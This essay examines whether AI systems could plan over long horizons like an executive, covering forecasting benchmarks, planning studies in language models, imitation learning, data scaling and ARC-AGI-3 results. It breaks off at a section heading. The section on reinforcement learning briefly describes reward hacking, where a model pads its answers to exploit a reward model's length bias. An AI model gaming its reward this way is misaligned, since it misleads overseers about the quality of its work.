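AI systems have improved quickly at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute extended the trend to estimate that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4.5, so the present gap may be quite different. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest with hundreds of human entrants. In Metaculus' separate contests for bots, the site's team of professional forecasters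 was still ahead of the bots that year.

These contests mostly test forecasts over the short time spans at which Barak and Edelman already expect AI to do well. The Metaculus Cup's questions resolve within months. ForecastBench asks some questions about events up to ten years away, but it began in 2024, so nobody can score the longest-range ones until 2034.

Even if models tied with superforecasters, we would not know whether the models were on their way to doing much better or whether both were close to the limit that chance imposes. We could find out by comparing results on questions with different time horizons. If models kept improving on one-month questions but stalled at the human level on two-year questions, that would support Barak and Edelman's curve. If their lead over people were just as large on two-year questions, the curve would have to bend much later than the essay suggests.

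### Training on questions about the past

Forecasting also offers a way around slow feedback. A developer can take a question from March, give the model only news from before March, and score its answer at once because the outcome is already known. The score works as a reward for RL, and it encourages honest probabilities because the expected Brier score is best when the forecast equals the event's true probability. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on past questions from a prediction market. It matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time.

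The method fails if the model can find out the answer. A model whose pre-training included text from April may remember what happened, and training will then reward it for remembering. Search tools can also leak the answer, because a web page dated February may carry a later correction or a link to a newer headline. The choice of questions can reveal the outcome too. If a file of resolved questions from 2025 contains "Will this company go bankrupt before 2035?", the company must have gone bankrupt, since otherwise the question would still be open.

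Leakage brings back part of the delay for long horizons. A question avoids leakage only if it starts from a date after the model's training text ends, and it can be scored only if its answer is known today. If the text ended a year ago, the longest usable horizon is therefore one year. Ten-year questions would require a model whose text ended at least ten years ago. Developers could train such a model, but it would have less text to learn from and would lack information about the present economy unless someone supplied it.

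Developers also have only one past to draw training questions from. They can write 10,000 questions about 2020, but the pandemic affects a large share of the answers, so the questions provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent ones would. A model trained on them might wrongly learn, for example, that airlines usually collapse.

An executive also needs to know what would happen under each possible choice, and old questions record only what followed the choice somebody made. Shops that cut their prices are often already losing customers. A model trained on their records could learn, correctly, that price cuts tend to come before bad years. It would earn good Brier scores but might still give bad advice to a shop that should cut its prices.

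## What next-token prediction can teach about planning

A language model has usually been pre-trained before developers train it on forecasting questions. Pre-training may teach the model about decisions whose results take ten years to appear, even though it scores each prediction immediately. The chess sacrifice example supports this, and a simple rule of probability makes the argument more general.

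### One-step scores and whole texts

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the whole text a probability of 0.09. The three logarithms are about −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Pre-training adjusts the model to raise the right-hand side of the formula, which is the same as lowering its negative, the loss. A model that learns to predict one token at a time therefore also learns to give high probability to entire texts, including their endings.

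Suppose the second chapter of a brewery's history describes how the directors borrowed heavily at a floating interest rate to buy a rival. In the last chapter, interest rates have doubled and the next word is "collapsed". A model that relies only on how such histories usually end might give that word a probability of 10 per cent, while one that accounts for the effect of higher rates on the debt might give it 60 per cent, which improves its score by the natural log of 6, or about 1.8. Over many such histories, training favours weights that connect the loans with the collapses.

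However, the incentive is small. If the history has 100,000 tokens, a model that punctuates slightly better and gains an average of 0.001 per token improves its total by 100. The model will therefore tend to learn spelling, grammar and stock phrases long before it learns the dangers of floating-rate debt.

The brewery's historian also makes the ending easier to predict. By the page before the collapse, the text has probably mentioned missed payments and a worried bank, so a model could predict "collapsed" without using the information about the loan. Foresight would be most useful right after the loan, but the next sentence may only describe the directors' celebration dinner.

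*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) discusses the chain rule as a defence of training by next-token prediction. The rule proves that for any distribution of text, including the writings of a brilliant strategist, some next-token predictor could reproduce it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that predictor.

### Preparing for later words

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later predictions use the internal numbers stored for earlier tokens. If a later prediction is wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computations that contributed to it. A model can therefore learn to calculate something at one token because it will help predict later ones.

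In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models do "pre-caching", which means computing something that doesn't help predict the next token but may help with later ones. Their alternative explanation is "breadcrumbs", in which a model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to be useful later too. For example, recognising that a text is about a brewery helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

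To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they used "myopic training", which prevents errors in later predictions from adjusting earlier computations. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

They first gave small models a stream of random numbers. At most positions the model only had to repeat the current number, but at random positions it had to add up a sine function of each of the ten previous numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though it doesn't help with the current output. Models trained in the ordinary way learned this method even when only one position in a hundred required the sum, so that each sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being used. In that case, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

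With ordinary English the difference was much smaller. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that received no information from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. But the training texts were only 64 tokens long, or about three sentences, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for anything further away.

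*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly halves the probability a model typically gives the right token. The myopic models still learned grammar about as well as normally trained ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter for information that was less local, such as how far through the story the model was.

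Rofin and colleagues also trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Such a model develops an internal record of the board, although it is given only the moves. They found that this record was less accurate for squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. If the same is true of text about companies, next-token training is a weak way to teach a model to keep track of a lease clause that won't matter for nine years.

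### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers can often predict a model's later words from its internal numbers, but this doesn't prove that the model has a plan. The model might compute those numbers only to choose the current word, and it might never use them to choose the later one. Better evidence comes from changing the numbers and seeing whether the text changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, writes rhyming poetry. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features (patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote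 a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

So the model had chosen a target and written towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after pre-training, so its planning may not come from next-token prediction alone.

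In an online discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gave a simpler example. A model that answers "An astronomer" must know that the next word starts with a vowel before it writes "An". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The smallest models always wrote "a", even before "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an" when it was correct, but did so less often when the researchers switched off its features for "accountant".

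Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if an internal representation of the goal first causes the model to produce it later and, second, shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models met the first condition but mostly failed the second. They usually began the second line with little representation of how it would end, then used the earlier text to find the rhyme as the end approached. When the researchers steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models switched to it about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

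In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, the internal numbers at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. When Ma and Rui replaced those numbers with ones from a different poem, Gemma switched to the other poem's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement did not change the other models' rhymes, which came directly from the last word of the first line.

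*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, and reports planning in all 23 models tested, including some with only a billion weights. Some tests altered the last word of the first line, which could change the rhyme even if the model didn't look at that word until it had to choose the rhyming word. A more convincing test took a finished second line without the first, removed its last word and asked the model for a replacement. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards that rhyme. This was also true of models with no training after pre-training, which suggests that next-token prediction can produce a little planning by itself.

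It is still unclear whether small models regularly write towards a rhyme, but even a whole line of verse is only about eight tokens long. Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text, and found that the models' internal numbers predicted the token eight places ahead no better than general word frequencies did. These models are much weaker than the best systems of 2026, which may plan further ahead, since planning increased with model size in several of the experiments.

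Events that are years apart can also be only a few words apart in text, as in "Buy the land now, because the railway will reach it in 2040." A model also doesn't have to keep a long plan in its internal numbers, because it can write the plan down and consult it later, as people do. An executive's hardest problem is choosing a good plan, and we can learn little about that from small models' difficulty with rhymes.

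### A shortcut that prevents planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan found an easy planning task that next-token training failed to teach. The task is like finding a route on a railway map where several lines start at one central station and never meet again. The model receives a list of every pair of neighbouring stations, in random order, and a destination at the end of one line. It must write out the route from the centre, and the only real decision is which line to take.

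During training, the model always receives the correct earlier part of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts the fourth station, it already has the correct third one and can look up that station's neighbour in the list. This shortcut works for every station except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

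Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first stop. To get that stop right, it has to trace the line back from the destination through every station. If each of five steps has ten possible operations, there are 100,000 combinations. A combination with four correct steps scores no better than one with none, so partial progress provides no training signal.

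The models scored 100 per cent on up to 200,000 training examples, yet on new maps of the same shape they chose the right line only as often as chance would, or 20 per cent of the time with five lines. When Bachmann and Nagarajan placed a model on a randomly chosen line, it nearly always followed that line correctly to the end, whether or not the line led to the destination. Mamba, a second type of network, failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

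The task became easy when the models had to give the route backwards, because each station has only one neighbour nearer the centre. Another experiment replaced the earlier stations with blank tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole route at once. This is a form of multi-token prediction, and it removes the shortcut. It worked on some of the easier maps, where a model learned the last stations first and then worked backwards. But on most maps the task became so hard that the models couldn't even learn the training examples.

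*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes how inconsistent this remedy was, and reports that models can learn the task with teacher forcing under some conditions, such as when training repeats the same map with different destinations. On other path-finding problems, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models with ordinary next-token training held information about later steps before writing the first one. On artificial grammars, that information mostly concerned the next few tokens. The railway map therefore shows that next-token training can fail when earlier parts of the answer make later parts easy, not that it can't teach planning.

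In company histories, each event often explains the next. A loan explains a purchase, the purchase explains the missed payments, and the missed payments explain the collapse. A model can learn each link without learning why a careful director would have refused the loan. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly conjecture that models writing novels will invent arbitrary conflicts and then force contrived resolutions on them.

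Their backwards route suggests that the order of the text matters. A board paper that sets out the likely consequences of a loan before recommending it gives the model the reasoning first, whereas a press release announces the decision and then gives reasons. Developers could train on more documents that put the reasoning first, or have a model write out the missing reasoning. Predicting a few extra tokens at a time would help less with company histories, because the loan and the collapse are several chapters apart.

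### When predictions become actions

A model that runs a company has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, but under teacher forcing it trains only on someone else's. *Looking Beyond the Next Token* (2025) describes how one mistake can then lead to others, a problem known as exposure bias. The risk compounds like an agent's risk of reaching a dead end, so a 1 per cent chance of error per token becomes about an 87 per cent chance of at least one error over 200 tokens. Many of those errors would be harmless, and Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a system could check its work and go back. But some mistakes put the model in a situation that its training data hardly covers. For instance, the records of a cautious firm contain little about what to do after running out of cash.

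In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how bad this could get. Suppose a model imitates a demonstrator for T steps. At each step in a familiar situation, it has a probability ε of doing something different. In the worst case, it never recovers from the first such mistake and loses one point at every step that remains. The chance of a mistake somewhere is at most εT, and the cost is at most T, so the expected loss is at most:

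εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 points. If each mistake lost only one point, the limit would be 0.1 points. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the first limit but doubles the second.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this growth isn't inevitable. Ross and Bagnell's calculation keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, but longer records contain more examples to learn from, so ε may fall. If the demonstrator follows one consistent rule at every step, and the model can learn that rule, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the task depends on the number of complete records and the complexity of the rule, and needn't depend on T.

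Their result applies to models that learn by raising the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, as language models do. The chain rule helps explain the result, because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to a measure of how well the model predicts the entire record. If every step can earn or lose a point, the limit on the expected loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the total at stake doesn't depend on the length of the task, as with a single prize at the end, the limit doesn't grow with T.

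This is encouraging for long tasks in which the same rule applies throughout, such as steering a ship or restocking a warehouse. It is less helpful for a chief executive, who has to deal with a start-up's problems in one decade and a conglomerate's in the next. Complete records of a company's decisions are also rare, and the people who made those decisions were seldom consistent.

Another remedy is to let the model act, then ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it gets into. Ross, Bagnell and a colleague later showed that this can prevent the quadratic growth. It works well for a driving simulator, but few successful executives would want to spend years advising a model on how to recover from its mistakes. RL doesn't need an adviser, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may also put more pressure on models to plan.

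### What the records leave out

Even a model that predicts the records perfectly may give bad advice, as with the shops that cut their prices. The problem is hardest to detect when nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision.

Suppose that 1,000 shipping companies each decide whether to sell some of their ships. In half of them, the largest customer is about to leave. The chief executive has heard this in private, and it appears in no document. Selling ships raises a company's chance of survival by ten percentage points whether the customer leaves or stays, but the companies in trouble are much more likely to sell:

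| | Customer about to leave | Customer staying | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold ships | 400 companies, 40% survived | 50 companies, 90% survived | 450 companies, 46% survived |
| Kept ships | 100 companies, 30% survived | 450 companies, 80% survived | 550 companies, 71% survived |

A model that reads the documents has only the last column to learn from. It will correctly predict that a company that sold ships had a 46 per cent chance of survival and one that kept them had 71 per cent. If companies use these predictions to decide what to do, all of them will keep their ships, which is the wrong choice for every one. Statisticians call this confounding. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates of the misleading percentages more precise.

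Predictions learned from other people's decisions also become inaccurate when the model makes the decision itself. In the records, a sale is a sign that the chief executive has heard bad news. The model has no such news when it orders a sale, so the sale is no longer a sign of trouble.

A language model may be able to get around this problem. If emails or board minutes mention the customer, the model can compare companies in the same position. Its training data also includes economics textbooks that explain confounding, and reports of experiments that assigned treatments at random. It could use these to reason about how selling a ship affects a company's costs and debts, as it could for the ferry company's fares. But it needs to recognise that something may be missing from the record, and next-token training doesn't penalise it for failing to. A shipping company also can't test the effect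 by selling half its fleet at random, the way a chain of 10,000 shops can run random trials of prices.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. A model that learns by imitating executives might likewise be able to outperform the best of them.

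The explanation involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks from its predictions. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as the players did, and near zero it almost always picks their most common move.

Suppose that in some position, 40 per cent of players find the best move and 10 per cent make each of six different mistakes. A model that imitates them faithfully finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. Lowering its sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73 per cent, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to about 98 per cent. The model can be more reliable than every player in the data because the players choose the best move more often than any one mistake. Goldberg's formulas for imitating clinicians had a similar advantage because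 they removed each clinician's inconsistency.

In the chess experiments, models trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 at very low temperature. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think the data must be diverse enough for the players' mistakes to cancel out.

The method makes things worse when people share a mistake. If 50 per cent of players choose the same tempting blunder and 40 per cent choose the best move, a model at low temperature will blunder nearly every time. Executives probably share more mistakes than amateur chess players do, because they read the same books, hire the same consultants and follow the same fashions. If most executives pay too much for acquisitions, a model trained to imitate them will too.

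Chess players also face many similar positions, so their choices are easy to pool. A model can pool executives' choices only if it recognises what different decisions have in common, which is easier for a routine pricing decision than for a merger between two particular firms. A low temperature can't help a model find a good move that hardly anyone in the data would play, because it makes rare moves even rarer. AlphaZero found such moves by playing against itself, which a company can't do.

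## How closely ability follows the amount of training data

Executives' hardest problems are often rare, so it matters how quickly a model's ability falls as examples become scarcer. Researchers have measured this by comparing how often something appears in the training data with how well models handle it.

### Counting the examples

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied models that connect images with text. They took 4,029 concepts, such as bird species and makes of car, from standard tests, and counted how many image-caption pairs in five training datasets contained each one. They then looked at how well 34 models recognised, retrieved or drew those concepts. Each tenfold increase in the count raised performance by about the same amount:

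accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. If b is 10 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points. The next 10 points take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more.

Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. Two uncommon warblers, for example, can look almost identical. The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for how closely the test images resembled the training images, but we can't conclude from counts alone that scarcity caused the errors.

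In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

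Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest. Giving the model relevant documents along with the question took much less computing and made it less dependent on pre-training. A company can do the same with its own records, so a missing rare fact is a fairly small obstacle for an AI executive, provided the system can identify what to look up.

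A simple calculation shows why extra text adds so few useful facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which most facts appear rarely. Suppose there are a billion facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose a model learns a fact once it has appeared a fixed number of times in the training text, and users ask about facts as often as texts mention them. A model that knew the 100,000 most common facts could answer 57 per cent of the questions. With a million facts it could answer 68 per cent, and with ten million, 78 per cent. Each step takes about ten times as much text and adds only about 11 points.

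### When the task is a method

Frequency also affects tasks that require no factual knowledge. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with one definite answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, even though the same rule decodes both. It was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often online.

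The same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they reported large improvements on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 still decoded only 47 per cent of the messages with the least likely answers, compared with 92 per cent of those with the most likely. It also wrote more steps when the answer was unlikely.

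These models are old, so the direction of the change is more useful than the exact figures for understanding the best systems of 2026. Writing out steps probably helps because it turns one rare operation into many common ones. The training data may contain few messages shifted by two letters, but it contains the alphabet many times, and a model can move along the alphabet one letter at a time. If so, a reasoning model's ability depends less on how often the whole task appeared in its training data and more on how often the parts did.

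Recall of facts is still unreliable in newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score doesn't show whether the errors were mostly about rare facts. Badhe and colleagues warn that the usual tests obscure failures on rare facts. If 95 per cent of a test's questions are about common topics, a model can get 99 per cent of those right and only 20 per cent of the rest, and still score 95 per cent overall.

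### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two Cohere language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, back to a sample of five million pre-training documents. They gave each document an influence score for each question by estimating how the probability of the model's answer would have changed if that document had counted slightly more in training.

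The most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of these documents explained the method in words or in code. Documents that influenced one factual question did not tend to influence others.

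The influence scores are approximations, and five million documents are a small part of the models' training data. Still, the result helps to explain why facts and procedures might need different amounts of data. A model can't work out one bank's founding date from another's, so each date has to appear in its training data. But a worked multiplication is evidence for a method that applies to every other multiplication. A pupil who knows the 100 products of single digits and how to carry can multiply any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

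To learn a procedure, a model therefore needs enough examples of the method, but not examples of every case. The cipher tests show that the number of examples still matters, since GPT-4 was worse at uncommon methods. They also show that a model may learn a procedure imperfectly and give the most likely answer instead of the one the procedure produces.

Strategy uses both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a cement company is considering building a plant before demand arrives, to deter a rival from building one. It needs facts about the rival's debts and the cost of transport, many of which it can look up. It also needs a procedure for working out whether the rival would still make money by building second. The same procedure applies to airports and chip factories, so a model could learn it from many industries and use it in one that rarely appears in its training data. In this respect strategy is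 more like finding slopes than recalling dates, which favours Ngo's side of the argument.

But mathematics textbooks agree on how to find a slope, whereas business books disagree about when to diversify, when to cut prices and whether to enter a market first. More text may just teach a model the most popular method. The cement company also has to decide which procedure fits its situation. If the rival's owner cares more about a family legacy than about profit, even a correct calculation of the rival's profits could be useless. Ruis and colleagues traced answers to problems where the right method is clear from the question, so their result doesn't show that models can learn to choose a method in the same way.

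### A test built to be new

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that recalling facts would help little. In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to let shapes fall as if under gravity. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Each task has a different rule, so the system has to learn each rule from a handful of examples.

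ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players must discover what their actions do and what counts as winning before they can plan how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level compares the number of actions a system used with a human baseline, so a system that wanders for hundreds of moves before winning scores poorly. To set that baseline, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

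When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Noqta, a technology company's blog, reports that the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another called the Provider Adapter.

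A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's actions. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can continue from them. The standard harness's 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with other models' scores, because that harness gives every company's models the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness.

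Memory evidently makes a large difference. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its history, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the earlier low scores therefore came from models losing track of what they had worked out, and those scores understate how well the models could learn.

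ARC Prize was more surprised by the number of actions, because it had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after the systems began to win. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes from the standard harness show that part of its method was to invent a compact shorthand for object positions, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves.

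The human baseline may slightly overstate how many actions people need, which would favor the machine in the comparison. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish games quickly but weren't paid to use fewer actions. Since trying a button can take only half a second, they may have pressed some just to see what happened.

### Better learning or more practice

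Scores may have risen because models have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or because developers have trained them on so many similar tasks that the test is no longer unfamiliar.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation favours the first. In a statement OpenAI published with Astra, he said the model showed a step change in its ability to solve novel environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so". The scored games were not public, so Astra couldn't have looked up the solutions, and its notes describe rules it worked out during play.

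Results on the older puzzles give some support to the second explanation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights and no training on general text. The company's researchers trained it on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76 per cent of the first version's public evaluation tasks, but only about 17 per cent of the second version's. Training on similar puzzles can thus produce a high score with little ability on other kinds of puzzle.

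Larger models' scores fall much less when the puzzles get harder. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96.0 per cent on the first version and 84.6 per cent on the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 and 68.8 per cent. These models may be better at learning than Cognizant's network, or they may have practised on both versions. The survey warns that the gains may come mostly from huge numbers of machine-made practice puzzles, and that nobody outside the companies can check their training data.

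Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning suggests that at least some ARC material was in that data. ARC puzzles are given to a language model as grids of digits, each standing for a colour (3 is green, for example). The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the model used the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Matching digits to colours doesn't solve a puzzle, but it shows that the model had already learned the format.

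Scores on the third version show how much a new format can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0, 68.8 and 0.25 per cent on the three versions. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because it depends on the number of actions, but a model that could learn any simple rule from a few examples should have done better. Six months later OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the third version. By then, developers had had time to study the public games and write thousands like them, and Sutskever had complained that developers take ideas for training from the tests. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training to show whether it trained the model in this way.

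I think both explanations are probably partly true, and they overlap. A system that has practised on 10,000 invented games may have learned how to explore a game, form a theory and test it efficiently. That would be a real ability to learn, and it's what Ngo hoped an agent would gain from a simulated world. The next test in an entirely new format could show how far this ability extends. If Astra did as well on it before any developer had seen it, that would be strong evidence for the first explanation. A drop to 1 per cent, followed by another quick recovery, would suggest that models still need practice on each new kind of task.

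Even if the first explanation is right, the games resemble only part of an executive's job. The player gets few trials but sees the result of each action at once, and everything relevant is inside the game. ARC Prize notes that the mechanics are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Do people need less data?

By a simple count of words, people learn far more efficiently than models. A child may encounter roughly 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, that is more than 100,000 times as much text.

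The answer changes if we count everything the child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human intelligence, has compared a child's data with a language model's in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 trillion bytes, at four bytes a token, so by this measure the child has had nearly twice as much data as the model.

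But most of those bytes are repetitive, since a kitchen looks nearly the same from one second to the next. People who have been blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and run organisations without any of them. Counting bytes also doesn't measure their quality. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, while a model in pre-training reads whatever text comes next. Choosing experiments makes each piece of data more informative, which may be partly why people need so few words.

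It is also unclear when to start counting training data. Amodei would count some of evolution as a person's training, which makes people look less efficient, but Erdil's comparison of genes and brains puts a limit on how much evolution could have passed on. By Chollet's standard, Astra's few actions in a game are only part of what its skill required, because its developers had already given it an enormous amount of pre-training and practice.

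A company that wants an AI executive can mostly ignore the earlier training, because the developer does it once for all customers. The company cares about how much experience the system needs after it arrives. Astra's results suggest that a system can need less experience than a person to learn a new game. A six-month trial against a new employee would make the same comparison in a real job.

Chance also limits how efficiently both people and machines can learn from data. In a deterministic game, pressing a button once can show what it will always do. But people and machines would need about the same number of acquisitions to tell a slightly better acquisition policy from a worse one. Even a perfectly efficient learner could use fewer only if it already knew something that made one policy more likely to be better.

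## Whether training on checkable tasks improves other skills

Because results in business are few and noisy, an AI executive would need good judgement before it started the job. Developers now improve their models' reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. No program can check whether buying a rival or closing a factory is the right decision, so this training helps with strategy only if the improvement carries over to such decisions.

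### Why mathematics and code came first

Before verifiable rewards became common, developers mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many reasoning tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning for reasoning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

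Mathematics and code suit this method because developers can find many problems with known answers or tests, and a program can check each answer quickly. A checking program is also harder to exploit than a reward model, which only approximates human preferences. If a reward model gives long answers slightly higher scores, the language model may learn to pad its answers instead of improving them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

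A program could check parts of an executive's work, for example whether a budget adds up or a delivery schedule breaks any rules. Training on hard, checkable problems may also teach a model habits that help with the rest. To solve competition mathematics, a model has to split a problem into parts, notice when an approach is failing and try another, and these habits would also help it assess an acquisition. But it might instead learn tricks that work only in mathematics.

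### From mathematics to other subjects

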